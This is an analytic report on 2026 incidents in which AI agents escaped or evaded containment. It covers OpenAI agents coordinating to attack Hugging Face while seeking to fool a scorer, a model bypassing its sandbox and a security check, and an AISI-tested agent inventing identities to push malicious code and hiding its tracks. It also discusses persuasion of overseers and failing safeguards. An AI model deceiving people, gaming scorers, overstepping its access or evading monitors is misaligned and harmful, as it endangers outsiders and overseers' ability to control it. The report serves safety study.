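OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the board. Of the 533 that were already active on it when the attack began,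 over 90 percent quickly took part.

All this coordination took little data. The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. If each entry was 250 characters long, they totalled 300 megabytes, or 0.03 percent of a terabyte of weights. With outgoing data capped at 100 kilobytes a second, stealing the weights would take nearly four months, but sending all the entries would take 50 minutes. Such limits are therefore a much weaker defence against an agent that attacks other systems than against one that tries to copy itself.

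The investigators also revised the early account of the agents' motive. Some agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, as Fortune (2026) reported in late July, but more seem to have wanted to learn how the test scored them. Many of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task. But they assumed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they thought Hugging Face might have clues.

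An AI system sorted a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their main motive. It classified about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely. OpenAI's report still describes the aim as finding solutions. With either motive, the agents were trying to get a passing score. They could have had one without attacking anybody, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat and would have accepted the answers they already had.

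Some agents agreed to risky experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so a wish for a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to the improvised board. Obstacles in their individual tasks explain how agents first came to the board, but explain less well why hundreds of them then worked on a shared project.

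The agents were often aware of the limits on their task, but this very rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found agents noting in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Fortune's report, by contrast, suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but went on using credentials it should not have had.

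These findings seem largely trustworthy, but the investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. Agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently only as small experiments. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had called for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs shortly before this investigation began. For now, the only evidence that training reinforced the misbehaviour comes from OpenAI.

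### Internal use, and other developers

On 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed problems with a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The company had given a limited number of staff access to the model, then paused that access because of how the model behaved (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

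In one internal OpenAI evaluation, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, although the contest's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leaked idea was harmless, but if it had been a valuable training method, closing the post would not have contained it either.

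In another case, which OpenAI describes as part of internal use, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model got around the check and openly stated that it was doing so. OpenAI added tests based on these failures, trained the model further, and introduced a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention since. That claim covers only several weeks of limited use, a short record for a model whose problems appeared only over long runs.

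| Date in 2026 | Stage | What OpenAI's agents reached or tried to reach | Weights known to have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Training | Other agents, through the package store; Hugging Face, with a stranger's credential | None |
| 26 June–4 July | Testing | Administrator control of the package store | None |
| 8–13 July | Testing | The internet, Hugging Face and two other outside services | None |
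| 19 July | Testing | Administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | None |
| Disclosed 20 July | Testing | GitHub, where the model published a result | None |
| Disclosed 20 July | Internal deployment | Other systems' private solutions | None |

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. Also in 2026, models broke into three outside organisations during Anthropic's tests, and there were breaches in testing at Meta and Google. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, in a case the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own cyber testing.

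### Harmful acts while small models train

Incidents at large companies are hard to study from outside because nobody else can rerun them. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled study of eight small open models with 4 to 14 billion weights, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately. The researchers used RL to train them to solve harmless programming problems, and a program ran and scored the models' code.

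The researchers then added one of 108 passages of context to the prompt. A third of the passages told the model outright to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third gave only background, for instance that poor recorded results might lead the company to abandon the model. Automated checks looked for code that did the assigned work but also caused harm, such as by altering the recorded results, deleting another model's weights, using up the machine's memory or sending data to an outside server.

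With background alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 74.4 percent. The other four models without a reasoning mode scored between about 21 and 29 percent, and the three reasoning models scored 3.3, 5.8 and 27.5 percent. These scores make harmful behavior look more common than it was, because a prompt counted as risky if the model did at least one harmful thing at any point in the training run. If a run produced 1,000 independent outputs, a score of about 74 percent would require a harmful act in only one output in 730.

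In a second experiment, which is more relevant to agents, two of the reasoning models had to search a folder for their task and found the same background in a file there. Their scores rose from 3.3 to 84.2 percent and from 5.8 to 69.2 percent. The researchers suggest that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their surroundings. If so, a model that looks safe when it only answers prompts may behave quite differently once it has tools.

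The reward also affected how often the model leaked data. In one case where the prompt told the model to leak data, training on the code score alone soon made leaks rare, though it didn't eliminate them. The model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, which earned it a low score. When the researchers also rewarded it for following instructions, leaks became more common. They expect that a more capable model could write a program that both solves the problem and does the harm, so the code score would no longer discourage it.

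The study is limited because the researchers planted the temptations, the models were far less capable than frontier models, and only three of the 36 background prompts seem to concern sending data out. It is better evidence of sabotage inside the training environment than of escape from it. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic under current practice, but they found that some sandboxes allow network access by default and that several open-source projects for this kind of training use no sandbox.

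### Faulty tests, or a warning

OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. This account implies that the main fault lay in the test, and there is a good case for that view. Agents that should have been isolated could find one another through a shared service, many of the tasks were impossible, and the usual safeguards were off. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some settings.

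Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the other view. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store, and after OpenAI rebuilt it, they got out again in about a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

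Blaming faulty tasks also offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI admits that it is difficult, at the scale of its training runs, to ensure that a model can solve every problem in the intended way. Some tasks will always be broken, and some agents will have a long time to work on them. Even the hundredfold reduction leaves a problem at this scale. Applied crudely to the 1,200 agents on the board, it would leave 12, and a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

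The evidence does not establish that greater ability makes a model more inclined to leave. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and differed at least partly in its training in persistence and collaboration. Its share of the attackers is also weak evidence of its inclination to leave unless we know how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. Among the small models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the larger ones were not consistently worse.

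Ability does affect what happens once an agent tries to get out. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May failed and left a stray file in OpenAI's package store. By July, agents facing the same kind of obstacle could get through, and another company had to rebuild its defences. Both readings can therefore be right. Broken tasks and loose isolation explain why the agents looked for a way out, and the same mistakes will do more damage as models get better at finding one.

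## Escape through people who read the model's outputs

Even if a developer closes every software route out of a sandbox, a model could still escape by getting a person to act on its behalf. The developer trains the model in order to use its answers, and the people who read those answers can do things the model can't, such as change a permission, copy a file or connect a machine to the internet.

Many people read a model's outputs before its release. Graders, some of them contractors, score its answers during training. Testers give it hard or dangerous problems and read long records of its work, and safety staff check its reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Engineers run the code it writes, often on machines with far more access than the model has. Managers may never open a transcript, but they rely on summaries the model may have helped write when they decide whether to continue a run or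 widen access.

A model might persuade some of these people to help it knowingly. An engineer might come to believe that the model is being mistreated, or just that a security rule is pointless and is holding up urgent work. Others might help without knowing it. An engineer may accept useful code that also does something harmful, or a manager may approve wider access after reading a report that leaves out a failed test. Even loyal staff can make these mistakes, since no one has to change their minds, so protection depends on whether they understand what they are approving.

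Graders cannot let a model out directly. But if they give higher marks to answers that sound convincing, training will make the model more convincing, whether or not it is right. Everyone who reads its outputs afterwards will then find them harder to judge.

### The boxed AI

The worry about persuasion long predates today's models. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an AI much cleverer than a human would talk its way out of a sealed computer, even if it could only exchange text with its programmers. People who wanted to contain such an AI this way couldn't imagine anything it could say that would make them let it out, so he offered to play the AI in a private chat. One of them would play the gatekeeper and stay in the conversation for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if the gatekeeper hadn't let him out by the end.

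He played two games that year, the second for $20, and reported that both gatekeepers let him out. After people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more, winning one and losing two.

The players agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else can tell how Yudkowsky won. He wanted the method kept secret because a sceptic who read the transcript would say they would never have fallen for that argument. But the secrecy stops anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on an employee. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin ran another 26 trials under looser conditions, setting no time limit and approaching the subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. No AI took part in any of these games, which are evidence that one person can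 sometimes talk another out of a firm resolution.

Yudkowsky's rules also limit what an AI company can learn from the games. The single gatekeeper had the power and the right to free the AI. The AI could win only if the gatekeeper freed it deliberately, so a gatekeeper who accepted a blueprint for a dangerous machine had not lost. The games therefore leave out people who help a model without knowing it. Yudkowsky suggested that others might test such a "Trojan Horse gift", a committee of gatekeepers, or a gatekeeper who could physically free the AI but had no right to. A real company is closer to these variants than to the original game, because no single engineer has the authority to release a frontier model but several may have the means.

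Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took up the problem more systematically in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They criticised various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An Oracle has no tools and can affect the world only through its readers, so one with goals of its own would have reason to choose answers for their effect on those readers.

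*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposed two ways to remove that reason. In the first, a chance event decides whether anyone will read an answer. If nobody will, a program later scores the answer against what happened, and the Oracle receives that score. If somebody reads it, the Oracle receives nothing. The Oracle can therefore gain only from answers that have no reader to influence. This method works for questions whose answers a program can check, such as next month's rainfall, and it assumes that the Oracle's only goal is its score.

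The second design limits how much an answer can contain. An Oracle that must choose one of 16 listed options conveys only 4 bits, which leaves very little room for an argument. A 400-token reply could carry up to 6,400 bits, at 16 bits a token. Neither design suits a model meant for writing software, but both help show what a restriction on outputs has to achieve.

### How persuasive models have become

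Evidence on whether AI can out-argue skilled people no longer depends on role-play. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, supported the work, and several of the researchers belong to it.

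In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the shift in agreement compared with that group.

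The researchers gave the human debaters a good chance to match the AI. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results. Each group except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
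| Best performers in a tournament among 1,154 such workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It helped little, if at all. In within-experiment comparisons, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be chance. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was above the AI's average. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

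The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05)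 with their sense that their partner had made things up.

When the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

These experiments don't show that a model could make trained staff break security rules. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy and at most £1 by donating, whereas an engineer who disables a safeguard may lose their job. Staff also know that they are reading a model's output, have colleagues to ask, and can end a conversation without giving a reason. Shifting the average opinion of a large group by 13 points is much easier than getting a particular person to do a particular forbidden thing. The researchers also told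 the models to persuade people, so the experiments measure ability, not whether a model would try this on its own.

Still, several common reassurances are weaker than they look. Knowing that a machine wrote a message may not help much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Knowing the subject helped only somewhat, as the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The effect fades, but that matters less for security than for elections, because a person can grant access in a few minutes and changing their mind later won't undo it.

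A model working inside a company would also have opportunities that the experiments did not include. It could talk to the same person every day for months and build a record of being right. Zvi pointed out in 2023 that persuasion tests tend to leave out blackmail, bribery, seduction and faked social proof, all of which work on people now. A model with access to internal messages might be able to try some of these.

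The number of readers also matters, because a model needs only one helper. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being talked into a serious breach. The chance that at least one gives in is about 3 percent with 30 readers and about 50 percent with 700. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. An experiment testing whether a company's own staff can be talked into a harmless breach of a realistic rule would be far more informative than another debate.

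The experiments bear more directly on people who help without knowing it. A manager who reads a long, fluent report full of specific claims is in much the same position as the participants, who could not pick out the false claims. The comparison isn't exact, because a manager has a duty to check and may have the means, though checking 37 claims takes far longer than reading them.

### AISI's test on the open internet

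In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people without anyone asking them to. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure hacking ability, in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently as a way to complete its task. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people, trying to get them or their AI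 coding tools to run what it sent. One member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code only in an isolated environment.

The agent used both ways of escaping through people. It tried to persuade the maintainer to approve something without understanding its purpose. Neither he nor the other targets worked for AISI or for a developer, so a list of a model's readers has to include anyone the model can write to.

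AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, since it had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. But the agents did act on people outside the scope of the test, so this was an escape in the wider sense. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

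Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. The large difference between models is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five therefore can't be used to estimate the rate in any other setting.

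The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, but this explains only part of the behaviour, because other agents did the same with all the instructions they needed. According to the technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real ..." If the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, it showed less willingness to deceive real people, but the maintainer would have received the same messages.

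Almost everything known about the test comes from AISI, which declined Scientific American's interview requests. Its report is still fairly credible on the main facts, since AISI is describing its own mistakes and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left. AISI plans an independent review with METR.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case, and maintainers routinely turn down strangers' code. An engineer reviewing code from their own company's model starts with much more trust.

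### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger on a par with hacking, making it one of four risk categories in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. In Zvi's summary of the levels, a Medium model could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, a High model would match "a country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. A rating at either of the top two levels could block a release or halt development.

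The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the persuasion category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of content.

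Zvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no response by society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. The only technical ground he could find for excluding persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and he thought OpenAI had misapplied it. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to change their minds back, so the harm may only look reversible. It could also convince its testers that it was not especially persuasive. In 2023 he had warned that the outputs of such a model would not be safe to read, and advised considering deleting its weights.

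The two sides are largely discussing different dangers. OpenAI's measures concern customers who use its products to influence the public, and a framework about sudden catastrophe may well be the wrong tool for that. But a ban on political campaigning doesn't protect an engineer who works with an unreleased model every day. OpenAI's new research categories include "Undermining Safeguards", which might cover a model that manipulates its overseers, but a research category has no threshold that would stop a training run.

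Zvi's strongest claim goes well beyond the evidence. A model that moves opinion by 13 points and leaves half of its opponents unconvinced is far from able to convince almost anyone of anything, so today's staff can read its outputs and still judge them for themselves. But persuasion can be measured, as Hackenburg and colleagues have shown, and a model that beats world-champion debaters is past the old Medium level in one-to-one conversation. The reason to track persuasion again is that a developer should know how fast this ability is growing before it makes the testers' own reports doubtful.

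OpenAI may yet restore persuasion to its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. The changes described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, earlier safeguards and stricter rules for scaling up training, with no mention of persuasion. When OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

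### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to let fewer people read the model's outputs. In the invented example above, going from 700 readers to 30 reduced the chance of a breach from about 50 percent to 3 percent. But a small group of readers is less likely to notice something odd in the transcripts, and its members will be tired. A company that built the model to help its whole staff also loses much of the benefit of having it. A reasonable compromise is to restrict free conversation with a new checkpoint until the first tests are complete, and to keep people who can change security settings out of those conversations for longer.

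Restricting the format of outputs works well where the answer is naturally short. A model that grades other models can return a number, and one that looks for faults can point to a line of code. Limits on length and speed would also reduce the risk from persuasion, judging by the experiment in which they removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, though a model as persuasive as an elite debater could still do harm. But companies pay for length and speed. At that experiment's average of 55 words every 92 seconds, a model would take nearly an hour to deliver a 2,000-word report, and there would be little point in using it for programming.

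The usual safeguard for code is a second reviewer. If a company accepts 1,000 changes a day from its models and a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing each change once takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers. Adding a second reviewer doubles that, and helps less than it appears to, because two people reading the same plausible explanation tend to make the same mistake. When models write most of the code, reviewers will be under pressure to skim, and the company will be tempted to hand the reviewing to another model.

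Automated review costs less than human review, but it still uses a lot of computing resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing power. A monitoring model doesn't get tired and can follow an agent's work as it happens. AISI had no such monitoring in July. Its agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it only on the 28th, through a general security alert. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. But an agent might be able to persuade the model monitoring it. Zvi suggested that a highly persuasive model might convince other AIs as well as people, and the agents in AISI's test did try to influence other automated systems.

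Since nobody can review everything carefully, developers get more from limiting what a reader can do alone. Few actions would let a model escape or greatly widen its reach: opening a network connection, moving weights, granting administrator rights, or giving more staff access to a new model. A company can extend the two-person approval that guards weights against theft to all of these actions, have the approvers work from system logs instead of the model's own account, and include at least one approver who has not been working with the model. This adds little work, because such requests are rare compared with changes to code. It is a good defence against an engineer whom the model has persuaded to help it, but a weaker one against harmful code that looks like any other change, since the engineer who accepts the code has no reason to ask for a second approval.

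## Escape routes that nobody has foreseen

Two-person approval, limits on outputs and caps on network traffic close routes that somebody has thought of. A model might still escape by another route, and testing known routes or listing more of them cannot prove that no others exist. To rule out all others, a developer would need a full description of everything the model can affect and every way those things can combine. If a model can reach 50 services on a cluster, there are 1,225 pairs of services and 19,600 groups of three, and services that are harmless alone may together give the model a way out.

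A software error can also be publicly visible before anyone recognises it as a security flaw. While testing its defences in autumn 2026, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code on other people's systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying error since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had been released. A reviewer who checked every public list of known flaws would not have found this one.

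For small programs, engineers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove mathematically that a certain thing never happens, whatever the input. Such a proof covers even routes that nobody imagined. But it applies to a written description of the program and the machine, so it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out.

Engineers tolerate gaps like these in most systems because nothing is searching for them. A program that fails on only one input in a billion may run for years without trouble. But an agent trying to raise its score tries one approach after another, notices what partly works and builds on it, so it is far more likely to find a rare gap than random use would be. A good safety record in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how well software will confine an agent.

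### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes a hardware experiment in which a search used a connection that its designers had not considered. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates, or produces a steadily repeating signal. They had a program evolve it on a real circuit board instead of designing it themselves. The program set switches that connected the components in different ways, scored each arrangement's output, and made altered copies of the best ones.

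One resulting circuit produced a repeating signal by picking up radio signals from nearby computer equipment and amplifying them, rather than by acting as an oscillator. Parts of the board served as an aerial. The score depended only on the circuit's output, so it also rewarded signals that the circuit had not generated itself. A simulated search could not have found this solution unless the programmers had thought to simulate the equipment in the room.

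In AI training also, a score based on results rewards any method that produces them, and a search can use whatever its surroundings contain, including things missing from the developer's diagram. A safety review done on paper has the same weakness as the simulation.

The experiment is weak evidence that a model would find a way out by radio, because the program could rewire the hardware, while a model normally sends instructions to finished digital chips, which engineers design to ignore small electrical disturbances. The circuit also only received a signal, so nothing escaped. In another respect, the comparison understates the problem. The search had no knowledge of radio and found it by trial and selection, whereas a language model has read a great deal about computers and can reason about which weakness to try next.

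### The incident of 20 September 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it had to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks from more capable systems, and spent part of the summer strengthening them. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet anyway. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The agent had to find information about the writer of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing relevant, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's files for the answer. It then started testing its network access and found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. After a trial question worked, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked about ways to reach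 more of the web.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for its training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run failed to stop automatically, however. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

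OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair because it consisted of 18 questions to a chatbot. It matters mainly because it was the first since the strengthening, so people who had just been looking for gaps had missed one. Security specialists already know this kind of gap. The incident is therefore good evidence that a competent team's list of escape routes will be incomplete, but not that models find routes no human could imagine. OpenAI also says its scoring already penalised this behaviour correctly, so developers cannot count on a penalty to prevent it.

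OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they should have had no contact with. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

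It reported that the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take effort, or routes that the monitors would notice, as they did on 20 September.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a developer watches 1,000 test runs, each with one agent working on one task, and sees no escape. If each run independently has the same chance p of an escape, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1000. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 per run. Statisticians approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

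| Runs without an escape | 95% upper bound per run | Escapes in the next 10,000 runs at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 | About 30 |
| 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 |
| 1,000,000 | About 3 in 1,000,000 | About 0.03 |

The true escape rate may be much lower than the bound of 3 in 1,000, or even zero. But a thousand runs without an escape are too few to show that the rate is one in a million. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests alone, and at a rate of 3 in 1,000, 30,000 runs would mean 90 escapes.

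Even this modest bound assumes that the developer notices every escape, which may not be true. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, but a thousand agents on one shared system in one week may amount to little more than a single test of that system, especially if some of them leave material that others can use.

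The condition most likely to fail is that later runs resemble earlier ones. Developers train new models to make them more capable, so the behavior of last month's checkpoint is weak evidence of how next month's will behave. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, five models left outsiders alone, and the method gives an upper bound of about 6.6 percent on the rate of unsanctioned actions from their 44 clean runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21 percent of its runs. Both figures are rough because the runs were not independent, but anyone who had seen only those five models would have been far too confident about Mythos 5.

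### When safeguards fail together

Developers guard against unforeseen escape routes partly by using several safeguards at once, so that if one fails, another may still stop the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this layered approach and says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Using several safeguards can reduce risk greatly if they fail independently. If each of three safeguards fails 1 time in 100, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose a shared cause also defeats all three at once 1 time in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. If the developer then made each safeguard fail a tenth as often, the chance of three independent failures would fall to one in a billion, but the total risk would still be about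 1 in 1,000.

A single cause might defeat the monitor, the network filter and the shutdown switch together. It might be an administrator's account that controls all three, or one engineer's mistaken belief about how the network works. It might also be the model itself, if it gains control of the machine that runs them. If a developer measured each safeguard's failure rate on weaker models, a more capable one may raise all three rates at once.

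The September incident is a small test of whether safeguards fail independently. Once the network restriction had failed, an automatic stop with an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing should almost certainly have worked. It failed too, possibly through bad luck, but more likely because the stop was much less reliable than that or because the two failures had a common cause. According to Business Standard, OpenAI has since added two separate blocks, each of which would have stopped this access on its own. Whether they would also fail independently against a different route depends on factors such as who configures them and which accounts can switch them off.

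Developers also have the fewest layers of protection to combine during training. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developer intends) during research, so it depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring.

### The dispute over "unknown unknowns"

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised a continuous process for finding emerging "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified. In his commentary that December, Zvi welcomed the promise but thought it insufficient, because he expected these to be the most important risks. He wanted an extra risk category, based on a mix of raw ability, intelligence and economic value, to stand in for dangers the named categories missed.

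The 2025 version went the other way. OpenAI now fully tracks a risk only if it meets the five conditions that ruled out persuasion:

- It is plausible, so someone can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so tests can follow the ability that would produce the harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
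- It is new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun.

An unforeseen route fails the first condition because nobody can identify the path. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. Zvi objected that revising a framework once a danger becomes known is completely different from treating unknown dangers as a category in advance. He said that to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is a doomed approach, especially with models that can act and copy themselves without help. A weak chess player can guard against every threat they see and still lose to a stronger opponent. The same may happen to a developer whose model is better than its staff at finding flaws.

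The dispute resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI admitted that this documentation would be hard to make as rigorous as that used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Zvi thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of current practice, but he worried about "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists dangers and answers them one by one.

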